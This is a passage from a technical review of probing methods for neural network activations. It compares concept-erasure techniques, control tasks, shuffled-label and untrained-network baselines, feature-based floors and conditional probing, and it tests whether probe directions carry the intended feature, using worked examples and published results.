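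Kumar and colleagues also show that repeated steps can keep removing information until none is left. They tested INLP on natural language inference, sentiment analysis, detecting mentions in tweets and an artificial task. The more strongly the label and the nuisance variable were correlated, the more of the label's features INLP removed, until a classifier for the label performed at chance. When the original classifier didn't use the nuisance variable, INLP either made it less accurate or made it start using that variable.

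With the three-direction model's numbers, the first step does little harm. If the length probe is a linear discriminant analysis, its weights lie about 5 degrees from v, and removing their direction leaves a difference of means of 1.80u − 0.13v + 0.25w. But long sentences are still true more often than short ones, so the two groups now differ mainly along u. The second length probe is therefore in effect a truth probe, and removing its direction leaves a difference of means of only about 0.2w, with the interaction almost unchanged.

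The outcome therefore depends on when the researcher stops. After the first step, a length probe would be less than 60 percent accurate on equal numbers of long and short sentences. A researcher with a small sample might mistake that for chance and stop, while one with a large sample would detect the remaining difference, continue, and erase the label's general effect.

### Making the subgroup means equal

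LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. It relies on the fact that a linear probe trained with a standard loss can't do better than a constant guess if the subgroups have equal average activations. In the earlier XOR example, logistic regression ended with all its weights at zero because the class averages were equal. Equal averages are also necessary, because a linear probe can use any difference between them.

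Many transformations make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a nuisance variable with two values, it is

new activation = h − d · (f·(h − μ)) / (f·d)

where h is the activation, μ is the average of all activations, d is the difference between the two subgroups' averages, and f is the inverse covariance matrix times d. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, f is the filter and d the pattern. The formula uses the filter to estimate the nuisance variable from the activation, then subtracts a matching amount of the pattern.

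In the four-sentence example, the difference between the long and short averages is (4, 0), so LEACE subtracts only from the first entry, and truth can still be read from the second. INLP fails on the same data because it removes a classifier's weights, which depend on the closest points instead of the averages.

LEACE removes part of the label signal when the nuisance variable is associated with the label. In the three-direction model, it makes the long and short averages equal, but these differ in truth as well as length. The difference of means becomes 1.65u − 0.12v + 0.24w, much like the result of centring. LEACE also leaves the interaction and any differences between subgroups in spread or shape, which a nonlinear probe could use.

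Erasure can also weaken the truth signal when the data are balanced, if u and v overlap. If they are 45 degrees apart, removing v altogether shortens the signal to 0.71 of its original length. Centring would leave the signal intact, because it subtracts a known amount from each subgroup and doesn't have to estimate that amount from the activation.

### Nuisance variation in a separate subspace

A transformation can remove a nuisance variable without harm only if the network represents that variable separately from the label. Recent studies have tried to find or create this separation.

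Srivastav (*Steering the Language Axis*, 2026) searched for a single direction that separates two languages in two small open models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. He took the activations for translated sentence pairs, found their 150 main directions of variation, and chose the one along which the languages differed most. Removing this direction in Qwen's last layer cut the share of Chinese characters in its answers to Chinese prompts from 89% to 18%, and most of the output became English.

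Removing the language direction in early or middle layers did not change the output language, so either one direction was not enough to erase language there, or later layers could recover it from other information. Srivastav interprets the English output as the model's default. That output also shows that erasure doesn't produce a neutral activation. His method sets every activation to the average position along the language direction, and the network evidently treats that position as closer to English.

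Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, treated wording as the nuisance variable and meaning as the property of interest. They wrote 1,400 starting sentences, each with 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with a different meaning. For each starting sentence, they looked for directions in which activations change a lot when the meaning changes but little when only the wording does. They called the space of these directions invariant and treated everything outside it as nuisance.

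Dasgupta and colleagues then replaced the invariant part of a sentence's activation with the same part from another sentence and measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities as a KL divergence. In nine models, the change was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase and 0.34 to 0.43 when it was a version with a different meaning, so the invariant part carries meaning that affects the output. The rest of the activation was not purely nuisance. Swapping it also changed the output, by similar amounts for paraphrases and for changes of meaning, and they acknowledge that it probably still contains some meaning.

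Their subspaces also apply only near one starting sentence. Each comes from ten paraphrases in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the paraphrases don't vary in most directions. A direction may count as insensitive to wording only because none of the ten paraphrases varied along it.

In *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, Kirti and Zylberberg (2026) instead changed how the network was trained. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to recognise eight types of blood cell, and penalised variation within each class along the directions that separate the classes. The nuisance variable was image damage, such as blur, with 11 types at five severities.

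In ordinary networks, 61 percent of the variation caused by the damage lay in the directions that separated the classes, compared with 16 percent in networks trained with the penalty. To find the nuisance directions, Kirti and Zylberberg subtracted the activation for each clean image from the activation for its damaged copy. Removing the ten largest directions raised accuracy on damaged images from 60.9 to 69.3 percent in the networks trained with the penalty, but lowered it in the ordinary ones.

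They estimated the directions on separate validation images. When they used the test images instead, accuracy appeared to rise to 76.4 percent, which again shows why a correction has to be fitted on separate data. The evidence comes from one architecture, with three training runs per condition, and most probing studies examine networks that someone else has already trained. For those studies, the main lesson is that much of the nuisance variation in an ordinary network may lie in directions that also encode the label.

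Paired inputs like these let a researcher remove the interaction as well as the offset, which the other corrections can't do. Suppose each sentence in the three-direction model has a long and a short version with the same truth value. The difference between the two versions is 6v + w for true sentences and 6v − w for false ones. From these differences, a researcher can recover both the offset direction v and the interaction direction w. Once both are removed, truth moves the activation along u in both subgroups. The direction w accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in the differences, so someone who removed only the largest direction would miss it. If the label exists only as an interaction, as with colour in Othello-GPT, removing w erases the label completely.

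The table compares the methods, using the same numbers throughout.

| Method | Difference of means afterwards | What it removes | What it leaves or costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2u + 2.4v + 0.2w | Nothing | The confound and the interaction |
| Crossed data, or weights that make all four combinations count equally | 2u | The association between label and nuisance variable | Different directions in each subgroup; any variable that wasn't balanced |
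| Discarding data until both classes have the same mix | 2u + 0.33w | The association | The interaction; 40 percent of the data lost |
| Resampling the test set | 2u + 2.4v + 0.2w | The confound's advantage in the score | The probe's direction, unchanged |
| Centring, or residualisation for a two-valued variable | 1.67u + 0.23w | The offset and a sixth of the label's effect | The interaction; differences in shape that nonlinear probes can use |
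| Subtracting the midpoint of the class averages in each subgroup | 2u + 0.2w | The offset | The interaction; needs both classes in every subgroup |
| INLP, one step | 1.80u − 0.13v + 0.25w | Most of the offset and some of the label | The interaction |
| INLP, two steps | about 0.2w | The offset and almost all of the label's general effect | The interaction |
| LEACE | 1.65u − 0.12v + 0.24w | Everything a linear probe could use to predict the nuisance variable, and part of the label | The interaction; differences in spread and shape |
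| Removing all directions found from paired inputs | 2u | The offset and the interaction | Loses any part of the label that lies along v or w |

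## What should a probe's score be compared with?

After correcting for a known nuisance variable, a researcher still needs a second score to tell how much of the probe's remaining score comes from the feature. That score comes from a task, network or classifier in which the feature can't help. Researchers use several such controls, which rule out different explanations.

### Random labels for words

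A flexible probe can score well by memorising. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict each word's part of speech. If the activation identifies the word, the probe can memorise which tag goes with each word, even if the network has learned nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes learn such a table. They used ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector depending on its context, and English newspaper text with 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, drawn in proportion to the tags' frequencies in the text. If "the" was given the tag for plural nouns, every "the" in the training and test data had that tag. Because a word keeps its random tag, a probe can apply what it has memorised to new sentences. Its expected score is at most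 the share of test words that also appear in the training data, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
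| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally good at the real task, but the large nonlinear ones also learned the random tags nearly as well as the real ones. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely affected tagging and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not help.

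Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. For the control version, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the control (93.0 percent) than on the grammatical task (92.3 percent).

Low accuracy on the control task rules out the explanation that the probe simply memorised an arbitrary table, while high accuracy shows only that it could have done so.

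Selectivity is harder to interpret than accuracy on the control task alone, because real part-of-speech tags are easier to learn from word identity than random tags are. Nouns tend to have similar vectors, so a linear probe can learn one rule for many nouns, whereas it has to learn each word's random tag separately. A probe can therefore be selective even if it has learned only which words are usually nouns. This complicates the interpretation in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which uses the same control for part-of-speech tagging and describes selectivity as isolating what the model's linguistic knowledge contributes.

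*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it has one tag everywhere. The best solution to the control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words, and this solution is a poor model of tagging.

The control task also depends on the network more than its design suggests, because each word always gets the same random label and the network's activations identify the word. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn the task, since the labels are random. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own method, which replaces the usual classifier with a prompt, scored 74.48 percent on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap made it the worst probe in the comparison by selectivity, although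 another test in the same paper had suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that the activations carry no information about the control labels because those labels are random.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe in bits instead of subtracting one accuracy from another. The score is the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. A probe that has to memorise a large table therefore scores worse, even if it is accurate. The paper reports that this method works with one of Hewitt and Liang's least selective probes, without the tuning that selectivity requires.

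### Shuffled labels and confounds

A simpler control is to shuffle the labels across all inputs and retrain the probe, keeping the activations, the number of examples with each label and the train-test split the same. The probe should score at chance on new inputs however flexible it is, because one sentence's random label doesn't help predict another's. Unlike a control task, shuffling therefore doesn't measure how much a probe can memorise.

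If a probe trained on shuffled labels scores clearly above chance, that suggests a fault in the analysis. Braun notes that the fault is usually in how the researcher standardised the activations or divided the inputs into folds. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how high a score can get by luck alone.

The researcher has to retrain the probe after each shuffle. In Braun's simulations, which contained no signal, a test at the 5 percent level that resampled the inputs but kept the probe fixed gave false positives up to 8.7 percent of the time. Shuffling and retraining gave false positives at most 2.5 percent of the time. With ridge regression, retraining takes little compute because the predictions are the labels multiplied by a fixed matrix, which only has to be computed once. Braun estimates that this cuts the time for 2,000 shuffles from 1.9 hours to 2.4 seconds.

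This test can't detect confounding, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to every nuisance variable as well as to the feature. In the three-direction model, the difference of means loses its component along the truth direction u, and it also loses its component along the length direction v because both classes now have the same share of long sentences.

Suppose a network represents sentence length and nothing about truth. If 80 percent of the true sentences and 40 percent of the false ones are long, a probe for truth will be 70 percent accurate. With shuffled labels, it will be about 50 percent accurate. On 1,000 test sentences, the difference of 20 points is more than twelve standard errors, so the probe easily beats the shuffled-label baseline even though the network doesn't represent truth.

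Any control that uses randomly assigned labels has this limitation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, states that high selectivity shows that a network genuinely encodes the target property. That claim is false in the example, where the probe's selectivity is 20 points.

### Shuffling within subgroups

Shuffling the labels separately within each subgroup does test for a confound. In the example, the researcher would shuffle the labels of the long sentences among themselves and do the same for the short ones. Two thirds of the long sentences and a quarter of the short ones would still have the label "true", so the association between length and truth would remain. Within each subgroup, the labels would no longer be related to the activations.

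A probe trained on these labels can use only length, so its accuracy will be about 70 percent, which is how well length alone predicts the label. If the network represents only length, a probe trained on the real labels will also score 70 percent. In the earlier network with a = 1 and b = 3, linear discriminant analysis scored 86 percent and the difference of means scored 72 percent. Compared with 70 percent instead of 50, the first score is still good evidence that the network represents something besides length, but the second is very weak evidence.

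Mehrafarin and Konstas used this control for their probes of step-by-step reasoning. Early activations lead to the correct answer more often, so a probe could do well using only an activation's position. To measure this, they shuffled the real labels among activations at the same token position. In a second control, they gave every activation at a given position the same random label, much as every "the" got the same random tag.

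| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |

The scores with shuffled labels are only slightly above 0.5, so position explains little of the probes' success. The probes score higher with random labels, which shows that the activations do contain information about position. The scores are higher because each position always has the same random label, whereas the real success rate varies only moderately between positions. A probe that decoded position perfectly could therefore reach an AUROC of 1 on the random labels, but not on the shuffled ones.

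Probes scored higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones in all 50 combinations of task and model. For one combination, Qwen on a causal judgement task, the difference was only 0.04.

This control covers only the variable that defines the subgroups. At any given position, some activations come from easy questions and some from hard ones, so shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and difficulty. The probes may therefore have learned to recognise questions on which many activations succeed. Shuffling the labels within each question would test this, because it keeps each question's success rate. Activations at the same position from the start can also be at different distances from the end, since some chains of reasoning are much longer than others.

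For part-of-speech tagging, the equivalent would be to shuffle the real tags among occurrences of the same word. "Love" would keep its mix of noun and verb tags, but the context would no longer predict which one applies. This would measure how well a probe can predict realistic tags from word identity alone, which random tags can't do.

With complete confounding, as in Sahoo and colleagues' data, shuffling within subgroups changes nothing, so the control gives no evidence for or against the feature.

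### Untrained networks

Another control keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with one that has random weights. If a probe does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its score is not evidence that training produced the feature.

Hewitt and Liang compared the two layers of ELMo with an untrained layer of the same type. All three received ELMo's trained vectors for individual words, so the untrained layer was random only in how it processed context.

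| Activations | Tagging accuracy (linear probe) | Selectivity for tagging | Accuracy for grammatical dependencies (bilinear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3% | 20.6 | 79.9% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 | 89.7% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 | 84.5% |

For tagging, the untrained layer scores almost as high as the trained ones. Its selectivity is 20.6 even though it has learned nothing about context, which confirms that high selectivity is possible with little more than word identity. For dependencies, the trained layers score 5 to 10 points higher, so training made dependency information easier to read.

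Hewitt and Liang argue that the second layer may still represent parts of speech better than its accuracy suggests. Probes on it are worse at learning random tags, so they can rely less on word identity and must get their accuracy from something else. This is plausible, but selectivity alone doesn't establish it. The second layer's selectivity is higher only because its probes are less accurate on random tags, at 65.2 percent compared with 71.2 percent for the first layer. This difference shows only that word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

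A higher probe score on a trained network than on an untrained one doesn't rule out a confound, because training also improves a network's representation of nuisance variables. A language model, for example, represents topic, style and language far better after training. If true and false sentences differ in topic, a truth probe could do much better on the trained model just because topic is easier to decode from it.

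### Floors and headroom

A more direct way to test a suspected cue is to train a classifier on the cue alone, without any activations, and use its score as the floor for the probe's score. Unlike a control with random labels, this test keeps the association between the nuisance variable and the real label. The classifier's features can be sentence length, the source of the data, or n-grams, which are short sequences of characters or words.

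Garg turned this idea into a scale for probe scores in a preprint from October 2026. Let T be the label, O the simple features and I the full input. For a numerical label, the ideal floor and ceiling are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the label once we know the simple features, and E averages it over the data. The floor is therefore the best R-squared that any predictor could get from O, and the ceiling is the best from I. The difference between them is the headroom. Garg places a probe's score within it:

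normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A normalised score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple features, and 1 means it extracts everything the input reveals about the label. An R-squared of 0.6 gives a normalised score of 0 if the floor is 0.6, but 1 if the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6. The network computes its activations from the input, so no probe can beat the ideal ceiling. A probe can easily fall below the floor, because the network may have discarded some simple features or stored them in a form the probe can't read.

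Headroom disappears if the label depends only on the simple features, because the floor then rises to the ceiling. It also disappears if the input is too noisy to reveal what else the label depends on, because the ceiling then falls to the floor. In either case, even a perfect representation could not score above the floor.

Garg tested the scale on small transformers trained to combine the results of several invented studies of one effect. The correct weight for each study depends on its reported variance and on how much the true effects differ between studies. The network's input doesn't include this second quantity, so the network has to estimate it from the results. The label was the logarithm of the total weight, and the simple features were the reported variances.

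| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R-squared | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalised score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's R-squared fell sharply on the shifted data, but the ceiling fell by about as much. The more likely explanation is therefore that the new inputs contained less information about the label, rather than that the representation got much worse. Garg could compute both limits exactly because the data were synthetic, but for real datasets they have to be estimated.

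### Published probes compared with a floor

Garg then estimated floors for four well-known studies of language models. For each study, Garg trained several kinds of classifier or regressor on simple features of the same training data, and kept the kind that did best on validation data. The ceiling is 1 for the Othello study, because the moves determine the board. Garg set it to 1 for the other studies too, which can only lower a positive normalised score.

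For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, the features were sequences of two to four characters in each name. The table gives the R-squared of the floor and of the published probes for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models.

| Dataset | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Normalised score, 7B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| United States places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 and 0.75 |
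| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 and 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 and 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 and 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 and 0.54 |

Spelling alone predicts a surprising amount about where in the world a place is, but the probes recover most of what spelling misses. They don't do so for places in New York City, where names often contain boroughs or street numbers. There, the 95 percent confidence interval for the spelling floor, 0.29 to 0.37, includes the larger model's score and lies above the smaller model's. These results don't show whether the probes use a map of the city or clues in the names.

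If a probe scores above the spelling baseline, the model adds information about places, but it doesn't necessarily have a map of them. The probe might be recovering only each place's country. To rule that out, the baseline would need to include country as a feature.

The Othello results show how much the choice of features matters. Garg used three increasingly detailed summaries of the moves, none of which simulates flipping discs. The most detailed gives the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. The table shows the normalised scores of three probes, with their accuracies in the headings.

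| Features | Floor for colour | Linear colour probe (0.74) | Nonlinear colour probe (0.89) | Linear "mine or yours" probe (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also who played on each square, and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The floors for "mine or yours" are almost the same as those for colour, at 0.62, 0.66 and 0.81. The linear colour probe appears to read something about the board that the network has computed if we compare it with the least detailed summary. But the most detailed summary shows that who placed each disc is enough to explain the probe's accuracy. The probe for "mine or yours" stays far above all three floors, so the network must be tracking flips.

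Part of the colour probe's deficit arises because the probe is linear while the floor uses decision trees. With a linear floor, the probe scores 0.74 and the floor 0.76. A more flexible floor is appropriate for testing whether simple features could explain the score, but a floor of the same kind as the probe is fairer for testing whether the activations make the information easier to read.

For Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, the floor was the score reached using only sequences of words and characters as features. Most floors within a single dataset were close to 0.5, but they were 0.99 for "larger than" comparisons and 0.97 for "smaller than" comparisons, because the answer can be predicted from the wording of the numbers. A truth probe's success on these comparisons is therefore little evidence that it detects anything beyond the text.

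Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another gave better evidence. For probes trained on the two sets of number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the floor was 0.49 and accuracy was 97 percent, which gives a normalised score of 0.94. For probes trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the floor was 0.50 and the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99.

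These floors rule out wording cues that carry over from one dataset to the other. They don't rule out a probe that tracks how probable a sentence is, because word counts can't reproduce a language model's probabilities. The second transfer is stronger evidence against such a probe. The correlation between probability and truth reverses in negated statements, so a probe that used probability alone would have failed on one of its training sets.

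The scale is misleading when the floor is far below chance. A floor trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" had an accuracy of 0, because the cues it had learned were exactly reversed. The formula would give a normalised score of 0.5 to a probe that merely guesses. In such cases, Garg reports the raw accuracies, which were 0.07 and 0.55 for probes on two Llama-2 models.

In the fourth study, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chat model's activations. Garg compared these probes with a classifier that used only the words and characters in the conversations.

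| Attribute | Floor | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The probes' scores all fall within the floors' confidence intervals. Language models wrote the conversations by playing users with the given attributes, so the text was supposed to reveal those attributes. Some of the cues came from the style of the model playing the user. A classifier trained on one model's conversations and tested on another's scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

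These results don't show that the chat model lacks a representation of its users. If a user writes "I'm retired", a text classifier can guess the user's age group, and a competent language model may well represent it too. A high floor means the dataset can't provide evidence either way. Floors this high also make the normalised score unstable. For education, a one-point deficit became a score of −0.24.

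Every floor also depends on the researcher's choice of features and classifier. A better classifier could raise the floor and turn an apparent success into a failure. Garg therefore recommends choosing the features before looking at the probe's score and, if no choice is obvious, reporting several sets of features in order of increasing detail.

### Conditional probing

Comparing a probe's score with a floor set by simple features can underestimate what the activations add, because the probe also has to recover those features from the activations. Conditional probing, which Hewitt and others introduced in 2021, avoids this by training one probe on the simple features alone and another on the features and activations together. The difference between their scores measures what the activations contribute beyond the features.

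Suppose simple features explain 60 percent of a label's variance, and the activations contain none of that information but explain another 30 percent. A probe on the activations alone has an R-squared of 0.3, below the floor of 0.6 set by the simple features. A probe on the activations and simple features together has an R-squared of 0.9, so the activations add 0.3. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised score is −0.75 for the activations alone and 0.75 for the combination.

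The original version of conditional probing used the network's own embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, as the baseline. Deeper layers often discard some information about word identity, which lowered their scores when layers were compared separately. Conditional probing showed that deeper layers add more than those scores had suggested.

Garg applied conditional probing to Othello, using linear probes and the most detailed summary of the moves. Adding the activations raised the accuracy by 0.18 for "mine or yours", but changed it by −0.001 for colour. The poor result for colour therefore cannot be explained only by the activations having lost the simple features. This test would not detect information about colour that only a nonlinear probe can read.

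A researcher who uses conditional probing to compare datasets also needs a ceiling. In the task with invented studies, the contribution of the activations fell from 0.58 to 0.31 on the shifted data, but this was still about 95 percent of the headroom for linear probes, which fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

### Surface differences in contamination tests

A benchmark is contaminated if the model saw its questions during training. A probe for contamination learns to separate suspect questions from a reference set that the model is believed not to have seen, but it may rely on any other difference between the two sets. In *Excess Separability*, Braun therefore requires both a run with random labels and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences.

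The surface classifier uses character sequences, text statistics such as length and the share of digits, averaged token embeddings, and the probability an independent language model assigns to the text. Braun defines excess separability as the probe's accuracy minus this classifier's accuracy. The classifier detects differences between the two sets of text, whereas random labels are a check for faults in the procedure.

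The classifier also shows whether a dataset is suitable. On WikiMIA, the benchmark with older and newer texts, it was about 86 percent accurate without using the model under test. Braun's method gives no verdict in such a case. For texts from the training and validation parts of the Pile, a large public training corpus, its accuracy was 49 to 52 percent, so any signal from a probe would be much easier to interpret.

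But subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy can itself produce false positives. Braun simulated data without contamination and varied the number of features in the classifier.

| Features in the surface classifier | Classifier's accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

A baseline classifier with more features has more weights to estimate from the same data, so it can become less accurate on new examples, which makes the probe's advantage over it look larger. This can happen with any baseline that uses thousands of n-grams and a small dataset. A researcher has to check that the baseline learns well from its features, because a long list of features doesn't by itself make it a strict control.

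Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes between layers instead of how high it is. The test weights each layer's accuracy, and the weights add up to zero, so the surface classifier's accuracy, which is the same for all layers, cancels out. But surface features can become easier or harder to read in deeper layers even without contamination. Braun therefore splits the reference set into two halves that differ in surface features, measures how the accuracy for separating them changes with depth, and subtracts that change from the probe's. In one set of simulations, this lowered the false positive rate from 72 to 5 percent.

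The method has not yet detected contamination in real models. Braun tried it on models whose developers had inserted a random part of a test into the training data, either 7 or 50 times. The surface classifier was at chance, as expected. One of the four comparisons gave a p-value of 0.0075, but it came from the model with fewer repetitions. The calculation also treated the subtracted baseline as exact, although the baseline varied more between random splits than the test statistic did between shuffles of the labels. Accounting for this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. A floor or other baseline is an estimate, like the probe's own score, so the uncertainty of a comparison has to include the uncertainty in both.

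### Matching the control to the claim

| Control | What stays the same | Claim that a clear gap supports | What could still explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random label per word | Inputs, network, probe and word identity | The probe did not just memorise an arbitrary table of words | Regularities among words; any confound |
| Labels shuffled across all inputs | Inputs, network, probe and number of each label | The score is not due to luck or a leak in the analysis | Any confound |
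| Labels shuffled within subgroups | The association between the label and the chosen nuisance variable | The activations predict the label beyond what that variable predicts | Other nuisance variables |
| Untrained network | Inputs, real labels, architecture and probe | Training made the label easier to read | Nuisance variables that training also made easier to read |
| Floor from input features | Inputs and real labels | The activations provide more than the chosen features and classifier do | Other features, or a floor that is too low |
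| Conditional probing | Real labels and the chosen features, which both probes receive | The activations add information to those features | Nuisance variables outside the chosen features |
| Floor and ceiling together | The definition of the simple features and the full input | The probe recovers a given share of the available information | Errors in estimating either limit |
| Random labels and a surface classifier | The two sets of text and the testing procedure | The sets differ in the activations beyond the surface differences tested | Surface differences that the classifier missed or learned poorly |

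## How can one test that a direction carries the feature and not the nuisance variable?

A probe that beats a strong floor detects more than the chosen simple features, but its direction may still mix the feature with a nuisance variable. A researcher can test the direction by applying it to new subgroups, by reversing the association between the nuisance variable and the label, or by changing the activations along it and measuring how the network's output changes.

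### Transfer to new subgroups

In leave-one-group-out evaluation, a researcher trains the probe on all subgroups but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every subgroup. Unlike a random split, this shows when a probe relies on a cue that works in only some subgroups. Reporting each subgroup's AUROC separately is best because an average of 0.75 could mean 0.75 in every subgroup, or perfect ranking in half of them and chance in the rest.

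Neuroscientists use two related scores. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) studied neural activity in monkeys and called a variable abstract if decoders trained on it in some task conditions also work in others. The first score, cross-condition generalisation performance, is a linear classifier's accuracy on combinations of conditions left out of its training data, averaged over different choices of what to leave out. The second, the parallelism score, is the cosine of the angle between the directions that separate the variable's values in different conditions.

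For a two-by-two example, take the three-direction model with a = 2 for truth, b = 3 for length, c = 1 for their interaction and noise of variance 1. The average positions along u, v and w are:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | (2, 3, 1) | (−2, 3, −1) |
| **Short** | (2, −3, −1) | (−2, −3, 1) |

Subtracting false from true gives (4, 0, 2) for long sentences and (4, 0, −2) for short ones. The cosine between these is (16 − 4)/20, so the parallelism score for truth is 0.6. The same calculation for length, with its directions among true and among false sentences, gives 0.8. For the XOR of truth and length, the directions among long and short sentences are (4, 0, 2) and (−4, 0, 2), so the score is −0.6. A probe along w could read the XOR with 84 percent accuracy, but a probe trained to read it only on long sentences would get most short ones wrong.

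One can test cross-condition generalisation by training a difference-of-means probe for truth on long sentences and measuring its accuracy on short ones. As calculated earlier for these strengths, the probe is 91.0 percent accurate on short sentences, compared with 98.7 percent on new long ones. The result depends heavily on which sentences are left out of training. If the training data contain only long true and short false sentences, the probe's direction is (4, 6, 0), which is mostly length, and its accuracy on short true and long false sentences is 8.3 percent. Averaging the accuracies from the two kinds of split would give about 50 percent and hide this difference.

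Noise lowers the parallelism score when activations have many dimensions. Suppose the activation has 4,096 entries and each of the four cells has 100 sentences. Noise then raises the squared length of each estimated direction from 20 to about 102, and the expected score for truth falls from 0.6 to about 0.12. For the same reason, two independent estimates of the direction for long sentences would have a cosine of about 0.20. Dividing 0.12 by 0.20 recovers the noise-free score of 0.6, so a researcher should report this second cosine along with the score.

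*Representations of common event structure in medial temporal lobe and frontoparietal cortex* (2023) describes Bernardi and colleagues' finding that the direction from low-reward to high-reward trials in hippocampal activity was the same whichever stimulus the monkeys saw. Bernardi's group also found that the activity was high-dimensional, which lets linear decoders read many arbitrary groupings of the conditions. Both findings can hold if the interactions are weak, as in Marks's experiments with "Alice" and "Bob".

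### New constructions and new styles

The groups left out of training can also be kinds of sentence. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested whether OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, represents the morality of an action or only words with moral associations. The test used 200 pairs of sentences that share a verb and differ in one or two mild words. For example, someone lies to his parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" a younger brother. The pairs fall into four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the people's roles. The constructions share almost none of the words that distinguish the moral versions from the immoral ones.

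Probes trained on three constructions and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8 percent accuracy, ranging from 80 to 91 percent depending on which construction was held out. A classifier using only word counts reached 59.8 percent. The probes' average was only one percentage point lower than the 85.8 percent they scored on new pairs from constructions in their training data.

This rules out a probe that memorises particular words, but a probe that tracks how pleasant individual words are might also transfer. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all more pleasant than "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty", and a word-count classifier cannot link words by their pleasantness. One construction offers some evidence against this explanation. In its example, someone gives bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, and the moral version contains the less pleasant word. The probes were still at least 80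 percent accurate on this construction. A baseline using averaged word embeddings would test the explanation more directly. Reblitz-Richardson also describes tests with held-out words and with paraphrases, but did not run them.

When a probe fails on a new dataset, it can be hard to tell which difference between the datasets caused the failure. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) therefore varied the style, specialty and source of medical questions separately. They took 500 exam questions from the MedQA collection, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had a language model write them in four styles: textbook, patient, clinical note and colloquial. They trained probes for correctness on the textbook versions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC on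 new questions in the textbook style was 0.775.

| What changed | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Writing style | −0.095 |
| Medical specialty | −0.031 |
| Source: MMLU-medical | −0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA | −0.21 |

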